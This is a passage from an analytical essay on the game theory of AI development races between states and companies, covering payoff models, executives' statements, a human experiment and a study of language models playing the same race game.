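Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{(1-s)/\sigma}$, where $s = 0.85$ is a racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins and $\sigma$ is a measure of uncertainty. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the odds rise about 4.5 times, so a state that starts level with its rival goes from a 50 percent chance to 82 percent. Its payoffs, rounded, are:

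| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | $0.18 - 0.123C$ |
| **Race** | $0.69 - 0.123C$ | $0.425 - 0.15C$ |

Racing is the better reply to a pause when $C$ is below about 1.6, and the better reply to racing when $C$ is below about 8.9. Racing is therefore dominant below 1.6 and pausing is dominant above 8.9. Between the two values the states are in a coordination game.

Pausing can be dominant here because a second racer raises the probability of catastrophe from 12.3 percent to 15 percent. The increase is small, so $C$ has to be large for pausing to be worth the lower chance of winning.

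The thresholds are sensitive to the other numbers. The formulas give these values for evenly matched states:

| Winner's advantage $W$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Racing is dominant if $C$ is below | Pausing is dominant if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, $\sigma$ measures how much luck, rather than speed, decides the race. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in the formulas.

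Someone who compares human extinction with second place in a technology race will surely judge a catastrophe to be far more than 1.6 times as bad, in this sense, as losing. But someone who thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction puts $C$ close to 0, and then racing is dominant. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing.

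The two states need not be evenly matched. Suppose that the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ as before. The outcome again depends on $C$:

| Cost of catastrophe $C$ | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.97 | Races, but would pause if the laggard did | Races whatever the leader does |
| 0.97 to 3.66 | Pauses whatever the laggard does | Races whatever the leader does |
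| 3.66 to 16.8 | Pauses whatever the laggard does | Pauses, but would race if the leader did |
| Above 16.8 | Pauses whatever the laggard does | Pauses whatever the leader does |

The top row is the leader-follower game from the last section, in which both states race. In the third row, the same two rounds of elimination lead both states to pause.

The strangest result is in the second row, where the laggard races alone and raises its chance of winning from 10 percent to 33 percent. The leader could restore its 90 percent chance by racing too, but that would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 15 percent, so it prefers to pause and accept a two-thirds chance of winning. This assumes that a pause gives the leader only a fixed handicap. If a pause went on for years while the laggard kept working, the leader would presumably lose its lead altogether.

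In both RAND's model and this one, somebody builds the technology even if both sides hold back. If restraint means that nobody builds it, the fear of losing matters less. Suppose that a lone builder causes a disaster with probability $r$, that success is worth $V$ to it and disaster costs it $D$, and that the status quo is worth 0. Building while the rival has stopped is worthwhile only if

$$(1 - r)V > rD, \quad \text{that is, if } r < \frac{V}{V + D}.$$

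If disaster is 19 times as bad as success is good, the risk of disaster has to be below 5 percent. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that has stopped can't win. The prospect of a Chinese victory, however terrible, is a reason to race only if China might be building advanced AI.

### Disputes over the premises

Opponents of racing have challenged each of the premises. Those who believe that winning is worth far more than losing usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough. A country might need to be fifteen levels of capability ahead rather than one, and such a lead would be hard to keep. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, and states can steal models. A rival that expected to be dominated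 could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The racer's best reply is that AI may soon do most AI research, so that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, supports part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such acceleration makes it more likely that nobody stays in control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. In RAND's inequality, faster self-improvement could raise both $A - B$ and $c$, so it doesn't settle the matter.

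Theft also weakens the premise that racing raises the chance of winning, since a rival can copy much of what the racer achieves. An advocate of racing can reply that a stolen model is of limited use without the chips to run and improve it. Brookings compares Alibaba's 53 billion dollars over three years with the 650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. But this reply implies that the United States is clearly ahead, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader has less reason to race than its rival. Abraham and colleagues add that accidents could provoke a public backlash and stall the country that hurried.

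The third premise is that the gain from racing outweighs the added danger. Many racers accept that AI could be catastrophic but argue that slowing down would not make it much safer. They say researchers need powerful models to learn how to make such models behave as intended, so developing those models more slowly would also slow safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop when a model fails them. And some dangers, such as misuse or a war to prevent a rival from winning, would remain even if every model did what its owner wanted. Reducing those dangers takes laws and treaties, which better AI can't speed up much.

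Amodei thinks the racers' argument was right in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

If the danger is large enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states are actually in this situation, which they call a trust dilemma. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the argument, a race maximises the risks of great-power war and loss of control, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. But a state can agree that it is in a trust dilemma and still race, because restraint makes sense only if the other side is likely enough to hold back too. With the RAND numbers above, the state would have to be more than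 60 percent confident of that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to try to show how racing stops being dominant. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, which leaves racing dominant. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that it would bring a decisive advantage, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

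Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing and restraint are both worth 3 against a restrained rival, but against a racing rival, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. This becomes a coordination game only if racing alone is worth less than 3, which it would be if the added risks also counted against a lone racer, as they do in RAND's model.

The rival may also not be racing at all. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no real race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and developers were still giving away many of their best models. Brookings likewise describes China as taking a different approach to AI from America's. Whether the rival is racing would be irrelevant if racing were dominant, but it matters a great deal in a coordination game. Racers and their critics argue about it so much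 that it suggests many of them think China's choice matters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against an opponent that will race no matter what. They think no opponent is like that, partly because one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. A one-shot model can't represent this effect because it holds the rival's choice fixed.

The premise that no agreement can be binding is less plausible for companies than for states. A government can impose the same limits on every company in its territory, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation to do this. No comparable authority governs both the United States and China.

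### What the heads of AI companies have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he said. Amodei said that a slower pace would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to reach. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* concluded that the executives are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

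What they said can be read in more than one way. If Hassabis meant that he prefers everyone pausing to everyone racing, his answer fits a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game or chicken, because players in all three have that preference. If he meant that DeepMind would choose to pause once everyone else had, pausing is its best reply to others pausing, so racing is not dominant for DeepMind. A better question would have been whether he would still pause if all his rivals had stopped and nobody could punish him for continuing.

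Amodei's concern with enforcement suggests a prisoner's dilemma, since players in a coordination game need only assurance that the others will hold back. But it is weak evidence about his own payoffs, because someone who would gladly keep an agreement would also want it to be enforceable if the other side might gain by cheating.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that the companies seem to see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Their need for assurance fits a coordination game better. In a prisoner's dilemma, the assurance would be useless, because a company would still do better by racing even if it were certain its rival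 would slow down.

Martin also gives a reason to suspect a real dilemma. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the announcements. If investors reward whichever company moves faster, a company may gain by racing even when its rival has slowed down.

The companies' actions so far are consistent with both games. In September Anthropic committed unilaterally to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which would help to verify a slowdown but isn't one. In November Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, and he did not make this conditional on anyone else stopping. If he means it, even for Anthropic there is a level of risk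 above which racing is not the best reply to racing.

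## Races in which rivals watch, respond and distrust each other

In the payoff tables of the last section, each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice. Real developers can watch each other for months or years, and a company that slows down may hope its rival will notice and do the same. A one-shot table leaves out that response, so it can make slowing down look worse than it is.

### Stopping in full view

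In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops, and it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is advancing, both face a hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

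In the simplest version, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$, and the firm discounts future profits at rate $r$. Suppose first that each firm must either stop now or race forever, and can't react to the other. As multiples of current profit, the payoffs are $1/r$ if both stop, $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha)$ for racing alone, $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta)$ if both race and $1/(r+\lambda+\beta)$ for stopping alone. With $r = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, they come to:

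| Hazard rate | Both stop | Race alone | Both race | Stop alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 1.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Coordination game |

When the hazard is below $\alpha$, a firm does better by racing, whether its rival has stopped or will never stop. If the hazard is also below $\alpha - \beta$, which is 0.25 here, the game is Deadlock, because both firms prefer racing together to stopping together. When the hazard is above $\alpha$, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does.

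Now suppose that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that the hazard is 1. Two steps of elimination settle what happens:

1. A firm whose rival has stopped gets 10 by stopping too. It gets less by going on, because its profits would grow at a rate of only 0.5 while it risked losing everything at a rate of 1. If it is rational, it stops.
2. A firm whose rival is still racing can work this out. If it stops, the rival will stop too, and it gets 10. If it goes on, it gets less than 10 whatever the rival does. So it stops as well.

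The first step requires only that a firm be rational. The second requires that a firm know its rival's payoffs and believe the rival is rational, as in other backward induction arguments. Plans to carry on after the rival stops are only weakly dominated, since they make no difference to the firm's payoff if the rival never stops. In the one-shot table, a firm that stops risks getting 0.7, but this can't happen if the rival is watching and rational.

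The argument extends to more firms, but each extra firm adds a layer of belief, and fewer of Kneeland's subjects managed each further layer.

If the hazard rises as the technology advances, the firms race at first and stop when the hazard reaches $\alpha$. Both would have done better to stop together when it reached $\alpha - \beta$. But if one firm had stopped then, its rival would have carried on alone, because the rival's profits would still have been growing faster than the hazard. In this model, watching each other helps the firms only once the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game.

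All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the technology that already exists stays dangerous, a firm has reason to stop only when

$$\alpha \leq \frac{\lambda'}{r + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the rate at which the hazard rises as the technology advances. A severe but constant hazard then never stops the race. A higher background risk even prolongs it, because the firms have less left to lose.

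### Slow detection

Suppose instead that news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. It arrives at rate $\omega$, so the average delay is $1/\omega$. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and still faces the hazard. If the rival races until it hears the news, stopping is worth

$$\frac{1}{r+\lambda+\beta} + \frac{\omega}{\omega+r+\lambda+\beta}\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{r+\lambda+\beta}\right).$$

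The first term is the value of stopping when the rival never hears. The second adds the benefit of the rival's response, which counts for less the later it comes. Stopping beats racing forever exactly when

$$\omega > \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}.$$

With the numbers above and a hazard of 1, the threshold is $0.05/0.75 = 1/15$. If news of a stop arrives more slowly than that, racing forever is the best reply to a rival that races until it hears of a stop. Both firms can then race forever in equilibrium, in which case disaster is certain. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that there are still equilibria in which both firms stop, so racing is not dominant.

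At a detection rate of 1/15, detection takes 15 units of time on average, while a race lasts only one unit on average before disaster. The rival's response then has a weight of less than 5 percent in the formula, but this is enough because stopping together is worth 10 and racing together only 1.2.

If news travels faster than the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second. A firm that holds out gains a little ground before it hears that its rival has stopped. This gain shrinks as news travels faster, so the expected delay falls roughly in proportion to $1/\omega$.

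### Doubts about the rival

The second step of the elimination also fails if the rival might not be rational. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is rational with probability $p$ and otherwise belongs to a type that never stops. Two rational firms could cooperate by stopping together at an agreed moment, or one could stop first and wait for the other to hear about it. With a detection rate of 0.5 and the other numbers as before, the formulas give these payoffs:

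| Plan | Rival is rational | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the agreed moment | 10 | 0.74 |
| Race until news comes that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |

A rational rival stops at the agreed moment in the first two rows, but in the last two it races until it hears of a stop.

Stopping at the agreed moment instead of waiting for news gains 4.55 if the rival is rational and loses 0.44 if it isn't. That is worthwhile if $p$ is at least 8.7 percent. Stopping first instead of racing forever gains 2.07 or loses 0.44, so it requires $p$ to be at least 17.4 percent. These two figures separate three zones of trust:

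- Below about 9 percent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above about 17 percent, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium. If $p$ is 50 percent, the chance that they do is at most 4.4 percent.

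The thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is so high that a firm loses little by stopping. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and both firms race forever in every equilibrium unless $p$ is above about 38 percent.

Faster detection can make cooperation harder. It encourages a firm to stop first, since the rival will respond sooner, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof, which tempts firms to break an agreement to stop together. If the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 to 1, raising the detection rate above about 0.43 eliminates the equilibrium in which rational firms stop together. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the rate passes about 1.79.

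In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Kreps and colleagues, doubt encouraged cooperation because each player had reason to hope that the other would reward it. In this race doubt has the opposite effect, because each firm doubts that its rival will ever cooperate. Common knowledge of rationality leads players to defect in the repeated dilemma, so doubt undermines a bad outcome. In this race it leads firms to stop, which is a good outcome that doubt undermines. A player who wrongly trusts a partner in a repeated game also loses only one round and can then retaliate, while a firm that has stopped for good cannot retaliate.

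### When firms can start again

Companies can usually resume development after a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed $g$. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard stays constant or rises with distance from the threshold, and it continues even if the firms pause.

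Two firms that are level at the threshold can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth. There are two cutoffs, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, they are 0.5 and 1:

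| Effective hazard | Can both race forever in equilibrium? | Can both pace forever in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

These results are for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current levels of capability and safety.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so they are in Deadlock. This classification is based only on their profits, and a firm that also cared about the public's losses would be more willing to slow down.

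Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together, but neither gains by slowing down alone. With a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing together 0.345. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down gets 0.340 if it paces itself until the rival catches up, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing on. The corresponding range in the earlier model was a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms could not sustain cooperation, but here they can, because each can threaten to resume racing. If both would race forever after any breach, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when both firms prefer it to permanent racing.

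Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If $g$ were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.4. A firm that paces itself would then give up less growth.

Racing need not be dominant even where it is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below the lower cutoff, two firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if they discount the future heavily enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan remains a best reply to the others' whatever has happened so far. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, as they do at 5 and 0.4.

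A rival might stand still as long as the firm keeps to the safe pace, but race forever if the firm ever goes faster. Against this rival, keeping to that pace is worth $1/(r - g\alpha) = 0.25$ and racing is worth $1/(r - \alpha + \beta + 0.4) = 0.227$. Racing is not the best reply, so it isn't dominant. No rational rival would adopt this plan, because it would do better by racing, so the plan doesn't appear in any equilibrium. The prediction that both firms race therefore depends on what they believe about each other, whereas a dominance argument would hold regardless of those beliefs.

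Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm deploys its internal models after a fixed lag, and until then its rival can't see them and they don't affect profits or risk. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then build a lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers as before, the paper's formulas imply that pacing can be sustained only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average time between the deployment of the first unsafe model and disaster. Pacing can be sustained at any lag if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, and at no lag if it is below the lower cutoff. Racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every lag.

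Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models. This conclusion assumes the firms are known to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper suggests the conclusion may be less reliable when firms seriously doubt each other.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round both chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The round also paid each player a small amount:

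| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so races averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth two pounds, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

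Unsafe is strictly dominant in each round taken alone, since 2.4 is more than 1 and 2 is more than 0.6. The race as a whole is different. If both players always play safe, each expects $50 + 9 = 59$. If both always play unsafe, each expects $50 + 18 = 68$, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Safe play by both is therefore better once the maximum risk exceeds $1 - 59/68$, or about 13 percent. For players who choose one action and stick to it, the expected payoffs are:

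| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Coordination game |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Coordination game |

The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, and none of the groups faced a risk in that range.

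Players could also react to each other, which lets a rival exploit someone who always plays safe. A rival who plays unsafe once and safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the other player's last move, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At the 90 percent risk level, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

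The participants chose unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 56 percent of the time when it was 60 percent, and 56 percent again when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted less unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60, and had expected people's general attitudes to risk to matter. The results supported neither prediction. (They added the 10 percent group later.)

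The clearest pattern, found in unplanned analyses, was that people had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafe if their rival had just done so. People who saw the race as a coordination game would behave this way, but the pattern doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because both players were reacting to the same history.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After their own unsafe move, players who were further behind tended to be less likely to choose unsafe. The experiment also left out shared danger, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who finished behind faced no risk from past unsafe choices.

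### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each model playing against itself. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human average.

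The models also responded to risk in different ways. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices for five of them, along with the human figures and the prediction of an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread through a population.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
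| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory at the lowest and highest risk levels, choosing unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest and in almost none at the highest. GPT-5-nano mostly chose safe even at 10 percent risk, where two players who always choose unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose safe.

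A legal move doesn't show that a model understands the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those about the current state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. These scores are a reason to test each model's understanding before interpreting its choices. They don't show that the seven were confused, because larger models may do much better.

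For most models, instructions had a much larger effect than the stakes did. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, the boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more unsafe play than the most cautious one. Among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to unsafe play. A model's choices in this game may therefore reflect its prompt more than how it would weigh speed against safety elsewhere.
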